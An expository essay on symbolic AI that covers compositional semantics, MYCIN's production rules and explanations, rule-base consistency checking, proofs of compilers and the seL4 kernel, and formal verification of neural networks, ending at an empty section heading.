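# Symbolic AI with explicit compositional structure, its verifiability and readability, and the brittleness of hand-written systems

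## What is a symbol-manipulating system, and what makes it compositional?

In symbolic artificial intelligence, a program computes by applying explicit rules to symbols. This approach dominated AI from the 1950s into the 1980s, and it is still used in theorem provers, compilers, tax software and tools for checking circuit designs. Most of the AI systems now in the news, including large language models, are neural networks. Engineers train a neural network on examples, and its behaviour then depends on a very large collection of numbers adjusted during training. A person who inspects the network finds these numbers rather than written rules.

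### Symbols, expressions and rules

A symbol is a mark that can appear in many places and count as the same mark in each, such as the numeral "4" or the word "ROD" in a medical database. Symbols are combined into expressions, such as "2 + 3". A system's syntax determines which arrangements of symbols count as expressions, and its semantics assigns meanings to those expressions. A rule permits a step from one or more expressions to another. A symbol system stores discrete expressions and transforms them by rules that refer to their form.

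Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) reconstructs the definition of a symbol system from the classical work on computation by Turing, Gödel, Church and others. In this reconstruction, the tokens are arbitrary and the rules operate only on their form, or shape. A pocket calculator turns "2 + 3" into "5" this way. Its circuits match and produce patterns, and the result holds for apples and for money because the designers chose rules that agree with arithmetic.

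Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built a claim about intelligence on this idea in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They described a machine called a physical symbol system. It contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, in which tokens of those symbols are physically related, for instance by being side by side. It also contains processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. A familiar example is a computer program, which is stored in memory as text until the machine runs it. Newell and Simon also required that any symbol be able to designate any expression, that expressions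 last until changed or deleted, and that the system have room for an essentially unlimited number of them.

Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. "General intelligent action" has the same scope as human action, within some limits of speed and complexity. They presented this as an empirical hypothesis that could turn out to be false, and compared it with the cell doctrine in biology and the germ theory of disease, which are short general statements that guide where scientists look. The comparison with germ theory is a little generous, because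 germ theory allows for the many diseases that no germ causes, but a single intelligent thing that was not a symbol system would refute the claim of necessity.

The merits of symbolic design do not depend on the hypothesis. Someone can reject it and still want the software in an infusion pump to consist of rules that an engineer can check.

### The principle of compositionality

A system that stored a separate meaning for every expression would be helpless before a new one. Compositionality is the property that avoids this. Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, states the standard version: the meaning of a complex expression is a function of the meanings of its parts and the way they are combined, and of "nothing else besides". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) credits the logician Richard Montague with a neat formal version. Write m(x) for the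 meaning of x, and let f be a rule of syntax that builds a complex expression out of the parts a and b. The language is compositional if every such f has a matching operation F on meanings, so that

m(f(a, b)) = F(m(a), m(b)).

On the left, f joins the parts and m then gives the meaning of the whole. On the right, m gives the meaning of each part and F then combines those meanings. Both sides must give the same result.

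A small language of arithmetic shows the formula at work. Its syntax has three clauses:

- Every numeral (1, 2, 3 and so on) is an expression.
- If a and b are expressions, so is (a + b).
- If a and b are expressions, so is (a × b).

Its semantics has a clause to match each of these:

- The numeral "2" means the number two, the numeral "3" the number three, and so on.
- m((a + b)) is the sum of m(a) and m(b).
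- m((a × b)) is the product of m(a) and m(b).

The plus sign is a mark on paper, while addition is an operation on numbers. In terms of the formula, the clause that writes a plus sign between two expressions is f, and addition is F. To find the meaning of (2 + 3) × 4, leaving off the outermost brackets as people usually do:

1. The clause for × built the whole expression, from the parts (2 + 3) and 4. Its meaning is therefore the product of m((2 + 3)) and m(4).
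2. The clause for + built (2 + 3), so m((2 + 3)) is the sum of m(2) and m(3).
3. The numerals mean 2, 3 and 4.
4. The sum of 2 and 3 is 5.
5. The product of 5 and 4 is 20.

The expressions (2 + 3) × 4 and 2 + (3 × 4) contain the same numerals and signs in the same order, but the first means 20 and the second means 14, because the rules for addition and multiplication apply in a different order. Without brackets the string has two possible structures, like the *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s example "big dogs and cats", in which the cats may or may not be big. The designer of an artificial language can stipulate which structure is correct, but linguists have to discover the structure of English from evidence. They analyse "the kitten sleeps quietly" in the same way as the sum, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality* does, with one meaning for "the kitten", another for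 "sleeps quietly" and a function that joins the two. In the arithmetic language, a writer can replace (2 + 3) with 5 anywhere without changing the total. Substitution is less straightforward in English. "Cicero is identical to Cicero" is trivial and "Cicero is identical to Tully" is informative, although both names refer to the same Roman, and philosophers still disagree about what follows from that for the principle of compositionality.

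Six short clauses cover infinitely many expressions and make general statements about them easy to prove. For example, every expression of the language, however long, means a positive whole number, because the numerals do and adding or multiplying two positive whole numbers yields another. Szabó remarks that the principle holds for most formal languages, which he finds not very surprising because it helps so much with proofs about them.

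A system can behave compositionally without anyone having written F down. A child who gets every sum right behaves as if she were applying it. A trained network that returned 20 and 14, and the correct value for every other expression anyone tried, would also behave compositionally, but an observer would have to infer the structure from that behaviour. In an explicitly compositional system, the structure is written into the design. In a program for the arithmetic language, F for the × sign is a line of code that an engineer can find, test on its own, or replace. Newell and Simon made a similar point when they wrote that "Neither machines nor programs are black boxes". They observed that nobody needs to build a hundred copies of a theorem prover to learn that it searches badly, because a few runs and a look at the program will expose the flaw. They were describing programs written by people,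 and their remark does not apply to a table of trained numbers.

### A rule from MYCIN

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics, applied the same kind of design to a much messier subject. As van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, explains, it recorded what it had about a patient as triples of an object, an attribute and a value, each with a certainty factor between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Its medical knowledge took the form of production rules, that is, statements of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude or do this". One of them, which appears in Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, comes to this in plain words:

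> IF the organism is gram-negative, AND it is shaped like a rod, AND it is aerobic, THEN conclude, with certainty 0.8, that it belongs to the class Enterobacteriaceae.

"Gram-negative" is a result of a dye test that sorts most bacteria into two groups, "aerobic" means that the organism grows where there is oxygen, and the Enterobacteriaceae include *E. coli*. The program represented each condition as a short expression in the programming language LISP. The condition about the dye test was `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`, where CNTXT stands for whichever organism is under consideration. Because every rule followed this pattern, the program could also translate its rules into English and use them to explain its advice to physicians.

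In Shortliffe's worked example, the certainty is 1.0 that the organism is gram-negative, 0.8 that it is a rod, and 0.6 that it is aerobic. The program takes the lowest of these, 0.6, as the certainty of the whole premise and multiplies it by the rule's own certainty of 0.8, so the conclusion is recorded with certainty 0.48. The value of the whole depends on the values of the parts and a fixed way of combining them, and the minimum and the product play the role that F played in arithmetic. The minimum may not be a good way to pool medical evidence, and van Melle concedes that certainty factors are not conditional probabilities, but a statistician who dislikes the procedure can identify exactly which operation they object to.

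A general procedure decides which rules to try. In forward chaining, a program with the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" can start from the fact A and arrive at C. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining. To find out about C, the program looks for a rule that concludes C, which requires B. It then looks for a rule that concludes B, which requires A. If no rule concludes A, it asks the user whether A is true. In Shortliffe's account, a consultation begins roughly as follows.

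1. The top goal is to recommend treatment, and the first condition of the rule for that goal is that some organism requires therapy.
2. RULE090 bears on this condition. Under it, an organism associated with significant disease requires therapy, so the program now needs to establish whether the organism is significant.
3. Five rules bear on significance. Under one of them, RULE038, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. The program now needs the site from which the laboratory culture came.
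4. No rule draws conclusions about the site of a culture. The program asks the physician.

Suppose the physician types "blood". Blood is on MYCIN's list of normally sterile sites, so RULE038 applies and the organism counts as probably significant, which is the finding RULE090 needed. If the answer had been "throat", which is on the list of nonsterile sites, RULE038 would not have applied and the program would have gone on to the other four rules. The program forms this chain during the consultation by matching the conclusions of some rules to the conditions of others, rather than following a sequence that a programmer wrote beforehand, so a different patient produces a different chain.

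### Why the knowledge base is kept apart

The procedure just described would run the same way on rules about bridges, because it contains no knowledge of bacteriology. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* therefore divides a system like MYCIN into two main parts: a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules, and an inference engine, the general program that applies them to a case.

The division made the rules easier to change. In the early years Shortliffe met regularly with two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, and could quickly show them the consequences of the rules they had stated at each meeting. Adding a rule did not require rewriting the others. The program filed the new rule under the attribute the rule drew conclusions about, and the engine then found it whenever a consultation called for that attribute.

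The division also let people use one half without the other. William Clancey attached MYCIN's knowledge base to a teaching program, GUIDON, which questioned medical students about cases. In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, Clancey (1986) calls the separation "the important idea" and reports that the same tutor then ran on the rules of SACON, a structural engineering system, after about an hour's work and a few adjustments for differences in how the rules were written.

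The separation between MYCIN's rules and its search strategy was never quite complete. The engine checks a rule's conditions in order and stops at the first that fails, so the order in which the author writes them determines which questions the physician has to answer. Shortliffe therefore recommended putting the most commonly used attributes first.

A neural network does not divide this way. It consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the examples. The code that runs a network is short and explicit, like an inference engine. But where MYCIN has rules, the network has weights, and usually no single weight stands for a fact about bacteria. Whatever the network has learned about *E. coli* is spread over many weights, most of which also affect its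 output on other subjects, so an engineer who wants to correct one conclusion cannot simply find and edit a rule.

The useful sense of "symbolic" covers only systems whose designs state what the expressions are and how they combine. A broader reading would include a network on a digital computer, since it manipulates 0s and 1s, but this would make every program symbolic and erase the difference between MYCIN and a network. As Wikipedia's article *Physical symbol system* points out, Newell and Simon's hypothesis would then assert only that intelligence can be digitized. The computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau replied that, on this reading, sufficiency follows automatically for anyone who is not a dualist or a mystic. Experiments are needed to determine whether training can produce something equivalent to a symbolic system without an explicit statement of the expressions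 and how they combine, so that a network that can process "John loves Mary" can also process "Mary loves John".

### Three ways in which symbols come to be written

Arguments about symbolic AI often treat "symbolic" and "hand-written" as the same thing. A hand-written system is one whose facts and rules people entered one by one. MYCIN was both symbolic and hand-written. A physician stated a piece of medical knowledge in English, and a programmer converted it into LISP. Clancey's *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* reports that four years of this work with physicians produced about 450 rules.

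A machine could have produced the rule about Enterobacteriaceae without a physician stating it. An algorithm that learns decision trees can search several thousand laboratory records for the tests that best separate one class of bacteria from the rest. It might well find the same three conditions, with a proportion counted from the records in place of the physician's 0.8. The result would be a symbolic model learned from data. An engineer might instead ask a large language model for a function that classifies bacteria, and the model might write twenty lines of code containing the same three conditions. That code would be as explicit as anything in MYCIN, although the model's weights are not. The decision tree and the generated code both count as machine-written programs.

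A physician, a learning algorithm and a language model could produce identical rules, but their rules tend to go wrong for different reasons. A physician may forget a rare organism, a learning algorithm's rules reflect the gaps in its records, and a language model can write a tidy rule that no evidence supports. The failures of hand-written systems are therefore evidence against symbolic systems in general only if machine-written programs turn out to fail in the same way.

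Advocates of explicit structure have long argued that people can check it and read it. Because someone can point to every rule and every operation that combines them, they say, a mathematician can prove what the system will do and a user can find out why it did it. Critics argue that hand-written structure breaks, often abruptly and absurdly, on cases its writers did not foresee. Shortliffe was aware of this danger in 1975. MYCIN then had 65 clinical attributes for describing a case, and he called it "a dubious assumption" that these covered everything clinically relevant.

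## What can be proved about an explicit system, and at what cost?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, a formal statement of what the system must do or must never do. Testing cannot give the same assurance, because a program that has worked on a million expressions of the arithmetic language may still fail on the next. A proof can cover every expression, because a mathematician can work through the three clauses of the language's syntax one at a time.

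### Proving a small compiler correct

A compiler translates programs from one language into another, usually from one that people write into one that a machine runs. Suppose the machine keeps a stack of numbers, like a pile of plates, and has three instructions:

- push v puts the number v on top of the stack.
- add takes off the top two numbers and puts back their sum.
- mul takes off the top two numbers and puts back their product.

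The compiler needs one clause for each clause of the syntax. The sign ++ joins two lists of instructions.

- compile(n) = [push m(n)], for any numeral n
- compile((a + b)) = compile(a) ++ compile(b) ++ [add]
- compile((a × b)) = compile(a) ++ compile(b) ++ [mul]

For (2 + 3) × 4 this produces push 2, push 3, add, push 4, mul. Listed from the top, the stack holds 2, then 3 and 2, then 5, then 4 and 5, and finally 20, which is the right answer.

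To show that the answer is always right, write run(c, s) for the stack that remains after the machine carries out the instructions c, starting from the stack s. Write v :: s for the stack s with v on top. The claim is that for every expression e, every list of further instructions k and every stack s,

run(compile(e) ++ k, s) = run(k, m(e) :: s).

Running the code for e has the same effect as putting the meaning of e on the stack. The proof, by structural induction, establishes this claim for numerals, then for each kind of compound expression, assuming it holds for the parts. Every expression is built from numerals in a finite number of steps, so these cases cover the language.

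For a numeral n:

1. The compiler's output is the single instruction push m(n), so the left side is run([push m(n)] ++ k, s).
2. The machine carries out that instruction, which leaves k to run on the stack m(n) :: s. This is the right side.

For a sum, assume that the claim holds for a and for b, whatever k and s may be. Then run(compile((a + b)) ++ k, s) equals each of these in turn:

1. run(compile(a) ++ compile(b) ++ [add] ++ k, s), by the compiler's clause for +.
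2. run(compile(b) ++ [add] ++ k, m(a) :: s), by the assumption about a, with everything after compile(a) in the role of k.
3. run([add] ++ k, m(b) :: m(a) :: s), by the assumption about b.
4. run(k, (m(a) + m(b)) :: s), by what the add instruction does.
5. run(k, m((a + b)) :: s), by the semantic clause for +.

The × case is the same, with mul in place of add. If k and s are both empty, the theorem reduces to the property a user cares about, that the compiled program leaves only m(e) on the stack.

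The proof fails without the general k and s. When the machine reaches the code for b, the value of a is already on the stack and the add is still to come, so an assumption that covers only programs that start with an empty stack and then stop would not apply. Finding a statement general enough for the induction to work is often the hardest part of such a proof.

An engineer who later adds subtraction writes one more clause of each kind and proves one more case, and the old cases still hold. Unlike addition, subtraction depends on the order of the two numbers. In line 3 the value of b is on top of the value of a, so the subtract instruction must subtract the top number from the one beneath it. If the engineer has defined it the other way round, the proof fails at line 4.

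Production compilers give up some of this simplicity for speed. If the same sum appears twice, an optimiser may compute it once and reuse the result, so the code generated for one part of a program depends on the parts around it. The theorem is still that translation preserves meaning, but the induction hypothesis has to describe much more of the machine's state.

### Checking a rule base for gaps and contradictions

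The rules in a program like MYCIN share a form, but no grammar guarantees that they cover every patient and never contradict each other. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that searched for such faults in ONCOCIN, a system that advised Stanford physicians on cancer patients in experimental treatment programmes. Two rules conflict if both succeed in the same situation with different results, and they are redundant if both succeed with the same result. One rule subsumes another if they have the same result and the other only adds conditions. A rule is missing if a situation calls for a result and no rule supplies one.

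The checker first sorted the rules into groups, each of which decided one value in one context, such as the dose of one drug in one course of chemotherapy. For each group, it listed every combination of values for the conditions in the rules and worked out which rules would succeed in each. The published example concerns the dose of the drug Cytoxan, just after someone had added one rule and deleted another. It has three conditions with two values each, which gives eight combinations.

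| Blood counts good enough for a full dose? | First cycle of chemotherapy? | First cycle since significant radiation? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | rule 80 applies |
| no | yes | yes | rules 667 and 67 are redundant |
| yes | yes | no | default rule 76 applies |
| no | yes | no | **no rule** |
| yes | no | yes | rule 82 applies |
| no | no | yes | **rules 600 and 69 conflict** |
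| yes | no | no | default rule 76 applies |
| no | no | no | **no rule** |

Rules 69 and 600 both apply to a patient whose low blood counts call for a smaller dose, and both cap the dose at 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface. Their conflict matters medically because only rule 69 also reduces the previous dose to allow for the low counts. When no rule covered a case, the program could draft one in English, with the conditions filled in and the dose left blank for a person to supply.

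The checker needed no patients and no working inference engine, because it treated the rules as data. Suwa and colleagues saw this as its advantage over trial consultations, since even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee a fully debugged knowledge base. They cautioned that only a conflict is certain to be an error. An empty row may describe a patient who cannot exist. Redundant rules do no harm in ONCOCIN, which uses the first rule that succeeds, until someone revises one of the pair and forgets the other. In MYCIN, redundant rules would make the same evidence count twice. MYCIN combines two favourable certainties x and y as x + y(1 − x), so a duplicate of the rule that gave 0.48 would raise the certainty of the conclusion to about 0.73.

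Each additional yes/no attribute doubles the number of rows, so thirty attributes give 2³⁰ rows, or about 1.07 billion. ONCOCIN's checker avoided tables this large because each table needed columns only for the conditions used by one group of rules. This works as long as each group uses few conditions. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a later program for rule bases built with an expert-system tool from the aerospace company Lockheed. CHECK also looks for unnecessary conditions and circular chains of rules.

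Neither program can check whether a rule is medically sound. If rule 80 prescribed 2,500 milligrams instead of 250, its row would still be complete and consistent. A stronger guarantee needs a specification written separately from the rules, such as a maximum safe dose.

### Why a small kernel is enough

A reader can check the compiler proof above by eye. But proofs about working software have many thousands of steps, most of them dull, and people make mistakes when checking them. Engineers therefore write these proofs in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Coq, which checks every step.

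The checker itself may have bugs, so its designers keep the part that must be correct, the kernel, small. In Isabelle, only the kernel can create an object of the type "theorem", using a limited set of operations that each correspond to a rule of logic. For instance, given the theorems "A" and "if A then B", one operation returns the theorem "B". The rest of the system, including its search programs, can obtain theorems only by calling these operations, so a bug in a search program can waste time but cannot make a false statement a theorem. Lean's outer layers instead construct the complete proof as data, which the kernel checks and a second, independently written checker can check again. The kernel applies the same test whether a mathematician, a search procedure or a language model found the proof.

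A kernel establishes that a theorem follows from the definitions and axioms people gave it. It cannot establish whether those definitions describe the intended compiler or the real processor, or whether people read the specification correctly.

### What a proved operating-system kernel cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps the other programs apart. (This sense of "kernel" has nothing to do with the one in a proof assistant.) Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind it, puts its size at 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covers 7,500 lines of the C. It takes 200,000 lines of Isabelle script, which people wrote by hand and the machine checked, or about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of program. Printed out, it would make a stack of paper half a metre high, and no one on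 the team could keep all of it in their head.

Design, documentation, implementation and verification took about 25 person-years in total. About twelve of these went into verifying the kernel itself, and much of the rest went into reusable tools and libraries. The whole effort produced 300 verified lines per person-year. At that rate, a conventional kernel of ten million lines would take more than 30,000 person-years, even if effort grew only in proportion to size. A full proof was feasible because the team chose a microkernel, which does as little as possible.

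*seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010) reports a proof that the kernel's C code behaves as its abstract specification allows in every possible run. The kernel therefore never crashes or performs an unsafe operation, provided that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are all correct.

Because the assumptions were explicit, the seL4 team could work on removing them. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues reported a proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the meaning of its C code, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access-control rules. The project still runs test suites, partly because the proof assumes that some of the kernel's code is correct.

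### Random tests on a proved compiler

CompCert is a compiler for a large subset of C. Its developers proved that the compiled program behaves as the source program specifies, which is the same general kind of theorem as the one for the arithmetic language. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested how well that guarantee held in practice in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*.

Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, which they compiled with several compilers and ran to compare the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which. The method works only if each program has a single correct meaning, which is hard to ensure in C because the language standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and lets the compiler choose freely in 52 more. Much of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code went into avoiding these behaviours.

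In three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the teams behind 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC compiled a five-line function so that it evaluated 1 > 255 as true.

Yang and colleagues also found bugs in CompCert, but none in its optimising middle stages, where they had found errors in every other compiler they tested. Six wrong-code errors came from the front end, which reads the source text and which the proof did not then cover. Two more failures came from the description of the PowerPC processor. It set no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits, so the assembler, which runs next, rejected the result. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more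 of the front end, six processor-years of testing found no wrong-code errors in the development version.

Csmith did not then generate programs with floating-point arithmetic, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so the tests could have missed bugs in how CompCert handles them. But the same tests found bugs in the other compilers. The comparison is some of the best evidence that a proof prevents errors in practice, because the testers had no stake in CompCert and were trying to break it.

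### Where the bugs in verified systems lay

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for the same pattern in a harder case, distributed systems, where several machines have to agree even though messages get lost and machines fail. They examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, totalling about 108,000 lines of program and proof. They read the code, fed the systems faulty network traffic and damaged files, and tested for bugs already known from unverified systems.

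They found 16 bugs, eleven of them in what they call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's server, for example, relied on one call to the operating system to deliver a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request arrived. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, as the published algorithm did, but Chapar's shim sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them, and a duplicated packet could overwrite newer data with older data.

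Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could lead a tool to accept an incorrect program. The last two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a duplicated packet could make a request take effect twice without contradicting the theorem.

The team searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the machines reach agreement. They did find many protocol errors among the known bugs of mature unverified systems. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, but the result agrees with CompCert's record. The proofs held where they applied, and the failures were concentrated at the boundary of the verified code, in interface code of only a few hundred lines. An engineer with a limited testing budget can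 focus on that code. The team built a toolkit to test it, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Limits that no tool can remove

Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, limits which questions about programs an algorithm can answer. It applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how their text is written, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program has that property.

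In outline, the argument uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually halts. Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program ever orders an overdose. Given any program P, we can write a new program that runs P with its outputs disconnected and then orders an overdose. The new program orders an overdose if and only if P halts. The checker could therefore decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

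The theorem rules out a fully automatic checker that is never wrong, always finishes, and accepts every program. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, as seL4 shows. A practical tool has to be limited in some way. It may sometimes answer "don't know", rely on a person for the proof, as Isabelle does, or accept only a restricted language. In the arithmetic language every program halts, so anyone can settle whether the result is even by running the program.

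Restricting a language usually makes reasoning faster as well. Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman made this trade-off famous in knowledge representation during the 1980s, with a pair of small languages for describing concepts. The smaller one could express "a person", "a person with a child" or "a person all of whose children are doctors". A program could decide whether one description always falls under another in time that grew, at worst, with the square of their length. The larger language added only a way to narrow a relation, as in "a person all of whose *female* children are doctors". That addition made the problem co-NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

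Production rules show a similar jump. If every rule concludes a single yes/no fact, forward chaining finishes in time proportional to the size of the rule base. If rules may conclude "B or C", the worst case again becomes exponential, as far as anyone knows. Worst cases are often rare in practice, though. To find a conflict among rules with 30 attributes, a modern solver searches for a single row in which two rules disagree, without writing out all 1.07 billion rows. One contradiction can let it discard millions of rows at once. Such solvers regularly handle problems with thousands of variables, though they occasionally get stuck on a small problem.

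### Proofs about neural networks

Some trained networks can also be proved to have certain properties. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their weighted total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If signals in such a network run only forwards, it finishes after a fixed number of steps, so Rice's theorem does not prevent such proofs. Each unit is either on or off, and for any one pattern of on and off the network reduces to linear arithmetic, which standard software handles easily. The difficulty is the number of patterns, which for 300 units is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this branching as the reason that general-purpose solvers could manage only very small networks.

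*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. As *DeepSafe* (2017) explains, the solver works out the linear part straight away and puts off the on-or-off choices, many of which turn out not to matter. The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype had 45 networks, each with 300 units, five inputs describing the two aircraft's positions and motion, and five possible pieces of advice. One property was, roughly, that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Some checks took seconds, some took days, and a few never finished.

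Newer tools rely on bounds. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two units, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The output y is their sum, and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5.

1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This does not prove the property.
2. Split the range. If x is at least 0, the second unit gives 0 and y is at most 1.
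3. If x is at most 0, the first unit gives 0 and y is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so the property holds.

Step 1 is compositional in a sense, because the bound on the whole follows from bounds on the parts. But those bounds leave out the fact that the two units are never on together, so the proof has to recover it by splitting. The compiler proof, by contrast, needed only the meanings of a and b. In a large network, losses like the one in step 1 build up from layer to layer, and the number of splits can grow very quickly.

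*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. On the ACAS Xu networks, three tools settled all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Across the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. The organisers and entrants choose problems that tools have some hope of solving, so this percentage does not show how well the tools would do on networks in general. The table gives the best result on several sets of problems, and counts a valid counterexample as a solution.

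| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | safety conditions hold in every state within set bounds | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | advice is acceptable across a range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Database and video-streaming functions | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | error stays within bounds; larger inputs give larger outputs | 194 of 194 |
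| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | the picture shows a vehicle at the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | small changes to the pixels leave the label unchanged | 160 of 200 |

Whether a network can be verified depends on its number of inputs as well as its number of parameters. Tools handled networks with tens of millions of parameters when these had only a few inputs, because a tool can divide a five-dimensional range into small pieces. For networks with thousands of inputs, the property to be proved usually covers only one photograph and its near neighbours, so a proof gives no assurance about the next photograph. The largest network entered had 138 million parameters and was paired with 18 problems of this sort. Commercial language models are at least a thousand times larger.

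Engineers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. One such network in the contest classified 83.5 per cent of a standard set of small photographs correctly, while ordinary training gives more than 95 per cent. For 66 per cent of the photographs, a tool could prove that the network's label was right and would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness scale.

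Eight of the thirteen verifiers returned at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, did so 94 times. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that a property holds is much harder to check. The contest could expose a false one only if another tool found a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers had an AI coding agent write over two months, had no recorded errors, but it too could have made false claims that went undetected. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to supply a proof with each claim that a property holds, so that a small independent checker could examine it, as the kernel does in a proof assistant. Rounding would remain a problem, since many of the tools assume exact arithmetic but the processor that runs the network rounds its results.

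One set of problems in the contest used networks of about 4,000 parameters each to classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A separate, much larger network first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the tools work only with these lists. The property to be proved is that every point in a certain box of such lists receives the right label. The problems' designers built each box around one sentence and a set of machine-made variations on it. Two tools settled all 1,080 cases and found the property false in 662 of them. In the other 418, the proof covers every point in the box, but a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside it.

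## Can people understand an explicit system by reading it?

A proof can show that a system meets its specification, but somebody still has to read the specification. A physician about to act on a program's advice also wants reasons. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, make the strongest claim that explicit systems can supply them. Doug Lenat led the Cyc project, which built a very large knowledge base of common sense by hand, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models. They argue that when an inference engine deduces an answer from stated facts and rules, people can inspect even a long argument, because the program can show every step and document the source of its knowledge. Their first requirement for a trustworthy AI is that a user can keep asking "Why is that?" and get increasingly basic knowledge, until the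 answers reach first principles or facts taken as given. They admit that this is a higher standard than people usually apply to each other.

Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that inference is much too slow in a logical language that can express anything English can. Most symbolic systems therefore use a simpler language, although Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc has ways around this problem. The choice of language also affects readers, because explanations will omit anything the language cannot express.

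### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN's designers wanted physicians to be able to question its advice. During a consultation, the program built a tree of its goals, such as identifying an organism, and placed each new goal that arose through backward chaining one level further down. With each goal, it stored the question it had asked or the rules it had tried, whether each rule had succeeded, and why any had failed.

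Whenever the program asked a question, the physician could type WHY to move up this tree or HOW to move down it. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes part of a consultation in which the program has just asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, its fifteenth question. The exchange then goes roughly as follows.

1. The physician types WHY. The program prints RULE037 and marks three of its conditions as already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, which means that it can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule concludes with certainty 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.
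2. The physician types WHY again. The program moves up a level and explains that it needs the organism's class in order to determine its identity, using RULE003.
3. The physician types HOW 1.3, the number of the line about oxygen. The program reports that RULE027 gave a certainty of 0.8 that the organism is facultative and 0.2 that it is anaerobic.
4. The physician types HOW 1.1, the number of the line about the dye test. The program prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

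The last answer is a fact taken as given, which is the kind of stopping point Lenat and Marcus ask for. The third shows that the program had listed "facultative" as established when its certainty was only 0.8, which a physician would not have known without typing HOW.

These explanations took little work to produce. Programmers wrote the rules with a library of 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template with blanks, so a new rule made from the same functions needed no new text. The program could also explain what it had not done. If a physician asked after the consultation whether it had considered steroids, it could reply that RULE543 would have used that fact, but its fourth condition was already known to be false.

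MYCIN recorded each step as it ran, so its answers described the reasoning that had actually produced its advice. It could also read its own rules, but Scott and colleagues did not try to make it read the code of its inference engine. Instead, they wrote what they knew about the engine into the explanation routines, so a programmer who changed the engine would also have had to update those routines to keep the explanations accurate.

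### What the rules left out

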